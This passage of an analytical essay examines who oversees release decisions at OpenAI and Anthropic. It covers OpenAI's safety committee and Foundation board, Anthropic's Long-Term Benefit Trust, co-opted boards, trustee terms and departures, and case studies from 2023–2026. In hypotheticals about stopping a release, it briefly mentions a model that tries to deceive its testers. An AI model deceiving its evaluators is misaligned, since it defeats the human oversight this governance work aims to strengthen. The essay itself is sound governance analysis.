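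Kolter's right to information has a similar weakness. He can observe the company's board meetings, and he must receive everything its directors regularly receive, as well as anything else they receive about safety. But this right doesn't help him if managers don't tell the directors about a failed test. Boeing's directors were in much the same position before the 737 MAX crashes, when safety reports reached managers but not the board.

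The memorandum offers the Foundation a way around this problem by requiring the company to give it free access to the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two organizations disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. In principle, the Foundation could use this clause to assign several engineers to Kolter's committee and let them examine an unreleased model themselves.

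In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." His answer was partly about safety research, which the Foundation doesn't need to conduct. But someone must still check the company's work, and the committee's members all serve part-time. OpenAI may have given the committee help without announcing it.

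Kolter's ability to get more help depends partly on people who also run or direct the company. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. If Kolter asked for twenty engineers and the company offered two, the dispute would go to the Foundation's board, where these nine have a large majority. The Foundation's power to remove the company's directors has the same weakness, because most of the voters would be deciding on their own seats or those of close colleagues.

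Nakasone, D'Angelo and Seligman sit on both the committee and the company's board. If the only other committee members are still Kolter and Christiano, the three with duties to both organizations can outvote the other two. California's agreement tries to limit the effect by requiring committee members and the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety questions. However, a director could sincerely argue that releasing a model early serves the mission because the profits will pay for safety research. The rule can't prevent financial hopes from influencing which arguments about the mission people find convincing.

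The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers also provide the yearly training in directors' separate duties. An independent trainer chosen by Kolter's committee would be better placed to warn directors about pressure from the company.

The attorneys general give these arrangements some legal force. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California can take disputes about its memorandum to court and can hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review major changes. OpenAI can't end the agreement alone, and the Foundation must notify California before any material change to the committee's authority, so a member who objected would know that at least one attorney general would hear about the change.

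### Anthropic's trustees and the release decision

The trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, but they have less control over one of the four seats. The board's nominating committee can reject their choice for that seat, or their decision to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, and let employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. KSL explains that stock exchange rules usually require an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company."

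Outside these elections, the trustees have no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, and the founders can decide those matters with their 50.1%. The Trust therefore can't use a shareholder vote to impose a safety policy that the directors have rejected.

Replacing directors would also be a slow way to stop a model. Suppose the trustees learn on Monday that a model due for release on Friday has tried to deceive its testers, and the directors refuse to intervene. The trustees could immediately replace three of the directors they elect, but three of seven is not a majority. To get a fourth, they might have to persuade the nominating committee or the employees, and all four new directors would then have to agree to delay the model. The trustees would have a better chance if the directors gave in to avoid removal. Over several years, choosing directors who take safety seriously could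 matter much more than any threat of removal.

Anthropic's charter also entitles the trustees to advance notice of board actions that could materially affect the company's business or organization, as Morley and colleagues described in 2023. Notice gives trustees time to object or consult experts, but it doesn't let them block the action. It may not help with a release if managers can approve it without asking the board.

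Anthropic's managers can usually go ahead with development or release without the board's approval. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the company's safety rules, make the final decision on whether its risk assessments, and the plans for development or release based on them, are adequate. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this process. But under Anthropic's published rules, managers need approval from the board and the trustees only if they justify going ahead in a particular way.

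That justification compares Anthropic's model with its competitors' models. Suppose a new model could help criminals break into hospital computers, but a rival already sells an equally capable one. Anthropic's managers might argue that releasing theirs would add little danger. If they rely heavily on this argument in a Risk Report, the company's published assessment of its models' dangers, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This is the trustees' most direct power over whether Anthropic goes ahead with a model.

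It may also explain a broader claim in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. The article appeared four days before Anthropic's public filing and described the Trust as able to block important company decisions. Approving these Risk Reports is a good example of such a power, but it covers only some releases.

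How often the requirement applies depends on a judgment about how much a decision relies on the comparison with competitors. Sharma refers to cases in which managers rely "heavily" on it, while *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rules by the research organization GovAI, says the requirement applies if the decision rests "partly" on it. If managers make that judgment themselves, they could avoid a difficult vote by emphasizing their own safeguards and mentioning competitors only briefly. The trustees could guard against this by reading every report and asking whether its conclusion would hold without the comparison.

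Anthropic (2026) announced in April that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust would receive regular briefings, could request an outside review of a Risk Report, and would have to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The Trust has no alignment researcher, and the changes give it a way to get technical advice from reviewers whom managers can't choose alone.

These rights are easier to change than the right to elect directors. The charter establishes the Trust's power over the board, but the approval of Risk Reports comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which describes itself as a "voluntary framework." Anthropic issued five versions of this policy between February and July 2026. One strengthened the trustees' position, and a future version could weaken it. OpenAI's committee has better protection, since OpenAI could not easily remove the committee's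 power to halt releases without a dispute with California.

Outside shareholders can do little to protect the Trust. Sharma explains that an investor or group can sue over a breach of the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the case. The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, a stake of that size would probably cost around $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold, but they may be the ones whose conduct is in question.

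Sharma also argues that a right to stop a release is of little use if the company can't afford to use it, and recommends that boards ask what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to roughly $8 billion over 90 days. That is a small fraction of the cash it held even before the listing, and it would keep earning money from its existing models. It could still lose customers or miss a revenue target because of a delay. But the trustees would have good reason to doubt managers who told them that waiting three months would ruin the company.

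### Oversight in the companies' safety rules

An oversight body can hold managers to their promises more easily if those promises are specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the rules that twelve AI companies had published for managing catastrophic risks. It uses 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 100% would mean that a company's written commitments fully met the criteria.

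Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, while the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. On risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would have scored 75%. A lack of technical knowledge therefore can't fully explain the low scores, since the companies could have copied much from one another.

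Many of the rules used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development, and left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Most companies also had no senior executive dedicated to managing risk. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion, three other companies scored 25%, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which employees check whether other teams follow the rules.

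These scores measure written commitments, not conduct. A company could score well while ignoring its own rules, or score badly while an energetic committee restrained its managers. A senior risk officer also differs from an oversight body, because the chief executive can usually overrule or dismiss an officer. Anthropic's high score on that criterion is better evidence that someone at the company is clearly responsible for safety than that anyone can stop the chief executive.

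Anthropic has since rewritten its rules in ways that could help or harm oversight. The trustees now receive briefings and have a role in outside reviews. According to GovAI, an independent party must also review any report on a very capable model that Anthropic publishes with significant redactions. But Anthropic no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what its competitors do. Version 3.4 of the rules contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

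Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused, less careful ones might set the pace. Stelling and colleagues had warned of the opposite danger, that companies which measure their risks against one another could all lower their standards together. Both dangers are real. The trustees' vote on Risk Reports applies when managers rely on that kind of comparison, so the quality of Anthropic's oversight now depends more on how the trustees judge those comparisons.

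OpenAI did not update its main safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, between April 2025 and September 2026, although it had said it would review them at least once a year. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the document still described OpenAI as a single organization and did not mention the committee's power under the 2025 agreements to demand safeguards. The committee still has that power, but an employee who consulted the rules during a dispute might not learn about it. In August OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

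In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It is narrower than the Preparedness Framework and applies mainly to models that OpenAI provides to outside users. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with outside testers, but under the new one it "may solicit" their input. California can penalize OpenAI for violating the new framework, so breaking the weaker promises now carries a clearer legal penalty than breaking the stronger ones. Kolter's committee could still insist that OpenAI keep the stronger promises, but it would have to use its own authority.

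### What a new member could change

A new member's influence depends on which decisions the body controls and how soon its choices take effect.

| Body | Main power | What one new member could affect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Demanding safeguards or halting a release | Individual models, within weeks |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Choosing the company's directors; settling disputes over staff and resources | The committee's support, and who directs the company |
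| Anthropic's Trust | Electing four directors; approving some Risk Reports | The board over several years, and a few models sooner |
| Anthropic's board | Supervising managers; approving the same Risk Reports | Budgets, executives and how closely the board follows releases |

Membership probably matters most on OpenAI's committee. If Nakasone thinks a model's weights are too easy to steal, he needs only two more votes on the five-member committee to delay the model. A bioweapons expert could do the same over a different danger. The committee also covers a broad enough range of subjects for one member's priorities to crowd out another's, so redirection could quickly show up in which models it delays and why.

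Appointing bankers to the Foundation's board matters more than the table of votes might suggest. Vélez and Vince are unlikely to decide a release, but they may help decide whether Kolter gets the staff he wants. A director who regards the Foundation mainly as a charity with a very valuable investment might see twenty safety engineers as an unnecessary expense. A banker might equally want more of them, because regulators expect banks to have large teams checking the work of traders and lenders. Either view could affect the committee for years without any dispute over a particular model.

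At Anthropic, most effects of an appointment to the Trust should take longer to appear. Bernanke could improve safety a great deal by helping to choose a director who later questions a bad decision, though outsiders would find it hard to trace the result back to him. The case for generalist trustees is strongest for choosing directors.

Voting on Risk Reports requires a different kind of judgment. Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model with dangerous hacking abilities because they expect a Chinese company to release a similar one within three months. Fontaine may know more than the other trustees about what that company can do, and could expose a weak prediction. But someone who sees falling behind China as the greater danger may accept the managers' argument too easily. An alignment researcher would be more likely to ask whether Anthropic's model had dangers that the Chinese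 one lacked, such as a tendency to deceive its testers. With only four trustees, whether one of them asks that question could directly affect the release, even before the Trust has replaced any directors.

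## Who chooses the overseers and where they go afterwards

Suppose the trustees give their empty seat to an alignment researcher who would know what to ask about a model that deceives its testers. She might still not press the question if Anthropic's chief executive suggested her, has a say each year in whether she stays, and could later offer her a well-paid job. Most people would expect a second researcher with the same training and opinions to be harder on the managers if a university had nominated him, he held a single long term, and the company had promised not to hire him.

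Managers who help choose the members of an oversight body can influence it without pressuring anyone. They can favor a candidate who already trusts them, and who may sincerely tell them what they hoped to hear. Protecting that member from dismissal wouldn't change what she says, because she isn't holding anything back. Fear of removal and hope of a job can lead other members to keep their objections to themselves.

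### Boards that arrived after the chief executive

The finance scholars Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen tested whether directors go easy on the person who was in charge when they arrived. Their *Co-opted Boards* (2014) calls a director co-opted if he or she joined the board after the current chief executive took office. This differs from Selznick's meaning, since it has nothing to do with whether the director comes from a powerful outside group. The measure is a fraction:

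co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

If six of a board's ten directors joined after the chief executive did, the figure is 0.6.

Coles and his colleagues studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010. On average, a little under half of the directors were co-opted. Where the fraction was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results. They were also paid more, although their pay was no more closely tied to performance. These companies also invested more, which the researchers interpreted as another sign of weak supervision, because executives may enjoy running a bigger business even when shareholders gain nothing from it.

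The study also separated independent directors who had joined before the chief executive from those who had joined later. The share who had joined before was a better guide to how closely a board supervised than the usual count of all independent directors. A director with no business ties to a company can therefore still be a weak check on its chief executive.

The results don't prove that loyalty was the cause. Boards have good reasons to pay successful chief executives well and keep them, and these chief executives also have more co-opted directors because they stay longer. The researchers accounted for time in office, which reduces this problem but can't remove every difference between chief executives who last and those who don't.

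### Applying the measure to OpenAI and Anthropic

Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, when D'Angelo was already on the nonprofit's board. All of the Foundation's eleven current directors except those two joined later. Counting only those who joined after Altman's return from his dismissal in November 2023 would exclude Bret Taylor, because he became chairman under the agreement that brought Altman back.

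| Board | Co-opted, counting from 2019 | Co-opted, counting from Altman's return |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Foundation (11 directors) | 9 (82%) | 8 (73%) |
| The nine who also sit on the company's board | 7 (78%) | 6 (67%) |

All four figures are well above the study's average, but they may be misleading. The measure uses the date a director joined as a proxy for the chief executive's influence. This is reasonable at an ordinary company, where shareholders usually approve the board's candidates, whom the chief executive has often helped to find. At OpenAI, however, the Foundation appoints the company's directors, and Altman has one of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. The measure also counts Christiano as co-opted, just like the two bankers, although he publicly criticized AI companies on the day he joined.

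The high figures could still be right. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried argues that the current directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, and Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, adds that Altman selected them himself. A chief executive with only one vote can have far more influence than that if colleagues rely on his suggestions. Dates can't show whether Altman has had such influence, so the Foundation would have to disclose who first proposed each director and whether it had ever turned down someone he wanted.

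The measure doesn't work for Anthropic's Trust. Dario Amodei has run the company since 2021 and the Trust dates from 2023, so every trustee joined after he took office and the Trust scores 100% regardless of how its trustees were chosen.

A more useful figure for the Trust is the share of members the company chose. In 2023 it was five out of five, because Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after what Anthropic described as a year-long search. It is now one in four, since sitting trustees elected everyone except Shah. But this share understates the lasting effect of the company's original choices. When the Trust elected Fontaine in June 2025, Anthropic's board had picked all the remaining trustees, and people often choose successors who think as they do.

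### How the trustees and the Foundation's directors get their seats

Anthropic's trustees fill vacancies by majority vote and must notify the company board's nominating committee in advance, according to Zinner. They must also consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, as Morley and colleagues explained in 2023. Consultation is weaker than a veto, but it lets managers describe a candidate as difficult before the vote. Because only three or four trustees vote, managers might need to persuade only one of them.

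Trustees serve one-year terms and can be re-elected any number of times. The Trust's lawyers wanted its members to reassess one another often. This makes it easy to replace someone who never reads the reports, but a trustee who irritates the others could also be gone within months. Because the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, they are more likely to drop a colleague for being disagreeable than for costing the company money. If the duty to consult covers renewals as well as new appointments, the chief executive can also complain about a particular trustee every year.

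The ban on equity doesn't settle how much overseers should be paid. An annual fee of $300,000 would matter little to a retired millionaire, but a professor who relied on it might hesitate to provoke the colleagues who vote on renewing her term. Paying nothing would remove that worry but limit the role to people who are rich, retired or employed elsewhere, and an outside employer can also create conflicts of interest. A modest fee that managers can't change would probably do the least harm.

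The OpenAI Foundation's directors also choose their own successors, but the people running the business are much closer to the decision.

| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation's board |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects new members | Sitting trustees | Sitting directors |
| The chief executive's part | The trustees must consult him | He votes as a director |
| Overlap with the company's board | None | Nine of eleven; at least two must stay off it |
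| Investors' power over the body | A large enough majority can change or end the Trust | No vote on its directors |

In the first three rows, the Trust looks more independent of managers. The last row favors the Foundation, whose investors can't dismiss it.

### The votes needed to override the Trust

Anthropic has always let stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent if enough of them agree. In 2023 it called these provisions a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, and said that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives part of an early version of the provisions. One way to meet the threshold then required, among other conditions, a majority of the founders' voting shares and a majority of the shares held by the company's earliest large investors.

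By October 2026 the charter no longer contained a way to override the trustees, according to loops, who inferred that any such power had to be in the trust agreement. Reports have put the threshold at 85% of the votes. If the founders' special share counts toward that total, the arithmetic is lopsided:

- **Without the founders:** all the other votes together come to 49.9%, so public investors could never reach 85% on their own.
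- **With the founders:** their 50.1% leaves 34.9 points to find among the remaining 49.9, or about 70% of the ordinary votes.

The founders would start with some of those ordinary votes because each also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Dario Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities under agreements that Rijo found among the documents filed with the share prospectus.

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, which suggests an easier route that wouldn't require the founders to have public investors on their side. Employees receive a special class of stock that has no financial value and votes on only a few matters, and they lose it if they go to work for a competitor. Some might side with the trustees in a dispute over safety, but they would be voting on a conflict that involved their own managers.

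The founders' special share disappears once the entity that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Trust's share has no expiry date. If the threshold for overriding the trustees stayed at 85% after the founders left, scattered public shareholders would have to reach it without them, which would be very difficult. The trustees may therefore be harder to overrule then than they are now.

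### Whether overseers should be hard to remove

In a paper that Gioino describes, Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, argue that overseers whom nobody can remove may harm both investors and the overseers' own cause. People who worry about safety usually take the opposite view and see an override as a weakness.

Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold Unilever investments held by their pension funds. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors by giving the Israeli company permanent rights to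 sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses.

Fried thinks Anthropic's arrangement is more workable because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will back off before a dispute leads to their dismissal. In his view, they can push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far."

The Ben & Jerry's story also supports a different lesson, that directors who are hard to remove can still lose. Unilever got what it wanted by giving away rights that the directors didn't control. One could respond by making directors easier to remove or by giving them control over such rights. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have tried this kind of arrangement (Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic), which is too few to show which response works better.

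Whether trustees should back off also depends on the dispute. The threat of an override protects the company from a foolish decision when trustees want to delay a model over a trivial flaw, but it also makes them less likely to stop a dangerous one. Fried's argument is strongest for overseers who might use their power for causes unrelated to safety, and weakest in the emergencies for which Anthropic created the Trust.

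Fried described a supermajority of investors restraining the trustees. An override that needs the founders' votes would be a different check. Because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, the trustees have more reason to worry about whether the founders will tolerate a decision than about whether an investor such as a pension fund will.

### Leaving over a conflict and leaving for a job

Five of the nine people who have served as trustees have left. Matheny left over possible conflicts with RAND's work, and Christiano left for a government post in April 2024. Both departures reflect well on the rules about conflicts of interest, but they also shrank the Trust, which appointed nobody new until Fontaine joined fourteen months after Christiano left.

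The gap came while the Trust's right to choose directors was growing in steps, the last of which came in November 2024. The first two directors the Trust elected, Kreps and Hastings, took their seats during those fourteen months. The only trustees then serving were Shah, Bahl and Robinson. The company had chosen all three, and none specialized in technical safety.

Kreps's resignation from Anthropic's board in May 2026 had an unusually large effect. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so the Trust's appointees had held an actual majority for less than two months. loops could only presume that Kreps resigned over a conflict of interest. A rule requiring the trustees to fill an empty board seat within, say, four months would have shortened the long vacancy that followed, though it might also have pushed them into a hasty choice.

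Cuéllar's departure raises a different problem, because he now works for the managers whose supervisors he helped choose. He became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of its policy work and its relations with governments around the world.

An innocent explanation is that Anthropic could have wanted to hire Cuéllar even if he had never been a trustee. He had recently stepped down as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research institution, and his experience in courts, universities and three presidential administrations suits the new post well. He may also carry some of the Trust's concerns into meetings that trustees don't attend.

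The timing of the first conversations about the job matters most. During Cuéllar's seven months on the Trust, Liddell and Narasimhan joined the board and Bernanke became a trustee. If Anthropic first raised the job in late July, it could hardly have affected those choices, but if it did so in March, he would have been helping to choose a director while hoping that the company would hire him. No public evidence suggests that this happened, but the ban on equity would not have prevented it, because it covers what a trustee owns now. An executive's job can be worth far more than a small shareholding.

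The prospect of a job doesn't always make overseers lenient. A trustee who finds a flaw that everyone else missed shows her skill, and a sensible company might hire her for it. But she has little reason to want to be known as the person who cost the company three months of revenue. The prospect of a job is therefore most harmful in the rare disputes where managers don't want her advice at all.

Even if Cuéllar did nothing wrong, the remaining trustees have now seen that Anthropic is willing to hire a trustee. This probably matters little to Bernanke, who retired from public office long ago. It could matter more to a mid-career researcher, the kind of person the Trust most obviously lacks. Similarly, Fidji Simo joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in March 2024 and became the company's chief executive for applications in 2025.

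### What each remedy would cost

A longer fixed term of five years, served only once, would free trustees from worrying about renewal. If the five terms were staggered, one seat would come up each year, and no group of trustees could replace several colleagues at once. But a lazy or biased trustee would stay for years unless the others could prove misconduct. Long terms also make mistakes slower to correct, which matters because Anthropic regards the Trust as an experiment.

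Past departures also give reason to doubt that a longer term would help. Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar all left for reasons that a longer term wouldn't have changed, and no trustee is known to have lost a renewal vote. A three-year term, renewable once, would be a reasonable compromise because it would spare trustees yearly votes without committing the Trust to a bad choice for five years.

Anthropic could adopt a cooling-off period by promising not to employ or pay any trustee for two years after they leave. A comparable US rule generally bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose finance chief worked on that audit within the previous year. A two-year ban would have kept Cuéllar out of his present job until August 2028, so either the company would have lost a well-qualified executive or the Trust would never have had him as a member.

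The second loss is more serious because so few alignment researchers are eligible already, and those who joined the Trust would be unable to work for one of the field's largest employers for some time. A shorter ban would discourage fewer people, but it would still need to cover consulting, or the company could hire a former trustee as an adviser.

A duty to disclose job talks would be much less burdensome. A trustee would have to tell the others as soon as the company mentioned a job, then stay out of votes on directors until she had declined the job or resigned from the Trust. The Trust would lose her vote for a few weeks, and she might be somewhat embarrassed. This wouldn't stop a trustee from privately hoping for an offer, but it would deal with the most worrying version of Cuéllar's case without excluding anyone from serving.

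A scientific academy could propose three candidates for one of the five seats and let the trustees choose among them. This would reduce the managers' influence over that seat and stop the trustees from choosing all their successors on their own. If the academy had been required to nominate people with expertise in alignment, an alignment researcher might also hold a seat by now.

The academy would then also have influence over the Trust. It could nominate its own officers, favor researchers whose work it funds, or care more about prestige than about knowledge of AI. Expertise and a public mission would not rule this out, since the farm colleges at the Tennessee Valley Authority had both. Excluding the academy's employees would help, since reports of harm rose most at companies where an activist investor's new director also worked for the investor. Nomination by a government would be riskier,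 because governments buy AI models and regulate the companies that make them. One outside seat seems worth trying, but filling all five this way would just replace one set of selectors with another.

When loops called for the trust agreement to be made public in early October 2026, outsiders couldn't check how stockholders might dissolve the Trust or what else bound the trustees. Bilanz still described the terms as undisclosed on October 22. Four days later Anthropic filed its registration statement, and Rijo lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the exhibits. Publishing the rules was the easiest remedy, and the stock listing achieved most of it. The one drawback is that managers or investors who want to get around the trustees can now study the rules too.

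Readers can't tell from a published agreement how the trustees use it. The trustees could publish how many people they considered for each seat, how many the company had suggested, and whether managers objected to the person chosen. Naming unsuccessful candidates would discourage people from applying, but publishing only the numbers would embarrass nobody. If the company had suggested eight of the ten candidates for the vacant seat, the trustees' formal right to choose would be worth much less than if it had suggested only one.

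## Decisions that put the overseers to the test

Five decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic since November 2023 offer some evidence of how overseers behave in a dispute, which we can't learn from how they get and keep their seats. In each case, a constituency had reason to want something that could conflict with safety or public benefit.

A board member may have had no influence on a decision that fits their background. For example, a company might turn down a weapons contract soon after a pacifist joins its board because its managers had disliked the contract all along. The dates of appointments and decisions can at least rule out some explanations.

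| Decision | Date | Oversight body | Members at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses Altman and takes him back | November 2023 | The nonprofit's board | Altman, Greg Brockman, D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner |
| Anthropic drops its promise to limit risk regardless of its rivals | February 24, 2026 | The Trust | Probably Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar |
| Anthropic refuses the Defense Department's terms | February 26, 2026 | The Trust | Probably the same three |
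| Anthropic limits the release of Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Trust | Probably the same three |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | The Safety and Security Committee | Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, with Christiano newly appointed |

The Trust's membership in early 2026 is inferred. Anthropic's January announcement of Cuéllar's appointment included a farewell from Robinson, and Bahl seems to have left at about the same time. Bernanke joined in July and Stubbs in October, so neither was a trustee when Anthropic made any of these three decisions.

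### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Altman and Brockman, the company's president, were on the board, so the other four directors made the decision. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, Toner researched AI policy, and McCauley and D'Angelo came from technology companies.

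Employees and investors wanted Altman back. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

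The board could replace the chief executive without anyone's approval, and investors had no vote on its members. Emerson's rule helps explain why this formal power wasn't enough. The board needed the employees, because it couldn't replace 700 people and without them little would be left of the company it was supposed to oversee. The employees needed OpenAI much less once Microsoft had offered them jobs.

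The board had technical expertise in Sutskever, who knew as much about OpenAI's models as almost anyone, but he soon signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The four directors lacked standing with the people who objected. They also gave the staff no examples of the dishonesty they alleged, so employees had little reason to take their side. The directors had been poorly informed even before the crisis. Toner said in 2024 that they had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

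The outcome suggests that an oversight body's formal powers have no effect when the people it depends on refuse to accept its decision. It is less clear that a dispute about safety would have ended the same way. The independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. That finding warrants some caution because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the settlement. But the old board's announcement hadn't mentioned a safety problem either.

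The board that followed initially consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. If Summers had joined a month earlier, investors might have taken the directors' complaints seriously because of his reputation, as supporters of prominent appointments would expect. He might also have persuaded the other directors not to dismiss Altman at all. As a former Treasury secretary, he would probably have seen sooner how badly investors would react, but it isn't clear whether that would have made the board wiser or more timid.

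The new board's record on safety oversight is mixed. It initially put Altman on the safety committee that would review his decisions. Peters, a reporter at The Verge, wrote that after a 90-day review, the committee itself recommended becoming an independent body. On paper, this was an improvement on the old board, which had no such committee, though the strongest powers came only after two attorneys general intervened. To show that the new directors redirected oversight, we would need to compare how the two boards spent their time, but OpenAI hasn't published either board's agendas.

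### Anthropic's promise to limit risk regardless of its rivals

Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did, which meant pausing if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, ended that commitment.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. For example, it considers models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that even governments with large resources could not easily steal the weights. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security and keep logs of all its critical development work. This plan mostly describes work to be done, and a company can do all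 of that work and still be unable to make the recommended argument.

Investors and customers stood to gain from the change because a pause would delay new models and the revenue from them. Neither group is known to have asked for it. Anthropic said it made the change because it feared that less careful developers would set the pace if it paused alone. It concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen," so it gave up the commitment before anyone had tested it. It did promise to try to follow the industry recommendations when confident that other developers were doing the same.

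The trustees should have had a chance to object. When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it said its board would have to approve any changes after consulting the Trust. If that rule still applied in 2026, Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar knew about the change before it took effect. They could have published their disagreement, resigned, or threatened to replace directors, although being consulted didn't give them a veto.

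None of the three is known to have done any of these things, and no public account describes what they told the board. The closest thing to a trustee's opinion from that period is Robinson's farewell in January, which said he had been impressed by how far Anthropic's commitment to safety "has endured as Anthropic has scaled and evolved." Anthropic was probably already drafting the new policy by then, but his remark was too general to show whether he had read it or approved of it.

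The new policy also gave the Trust its vote on some Risk Reports. The trustees may have demanded this in return for accepting a weaker promise, which would be an example of oversight extending its reach. But the managers may just as well have offered it unprompted to make the change look less drastic. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the earlier drafts.

The change can be explained without Fontaine's influence. Anthropic's managers founded the company to build a technology they considered dangerous, partly on the theory that careful developers should be among the leaders. They already had reason to believe that a careful developer shouldn't let others get ahead, though a defense expert who worries about China would readily agree.

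By the measures in the first section's table, the looser standard counts against the claim that appointments had extended the Trust's reach by February 2026. It could reflect redirection, if the trustees had come to see competition as the greater danger, or no effect, if the managers listened but did what they had already planned. There is too little evidence to choose between these two explanations.

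### The Defense Department's terms for Claude

On the day the new policy took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and demanded that Anthropic change its contracts to allow more uses of Claude, its family of models. The two events were probably unrelated. The safety policy must have taken much longer than a day to write, and Hegseth was not asking Anthropic to build new models faster.

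Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of an appeals court's opinion, gives the most detailed account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January, Hegseth ordered his department to put language allowing any lawful use into its AI contracts. At the meeting, he gave Amodei until February 27 to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

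Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3. Three days later, his department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) called the step unprecedented against an American company. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation before its stock listing.

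The department argued that Anthropic might interfere with a military operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to the company's ability to change Claude's safeguards and weights. He also mentioned an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court linked this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it could not switch Claude off remotely.

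### Two labels and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws to label Anthropic a risk, and Anthropic challenged each label in a different court.

| | Section 3252, a narrower defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| **Early ruling** | March 26: for Anthropic | April 8: refused to suspend the label |
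| **Main ruling** | August 27: set the label aside | September 25: upheld the label, 2–1 |
| **Next step** | Observers expected the government to appeal | October 13: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

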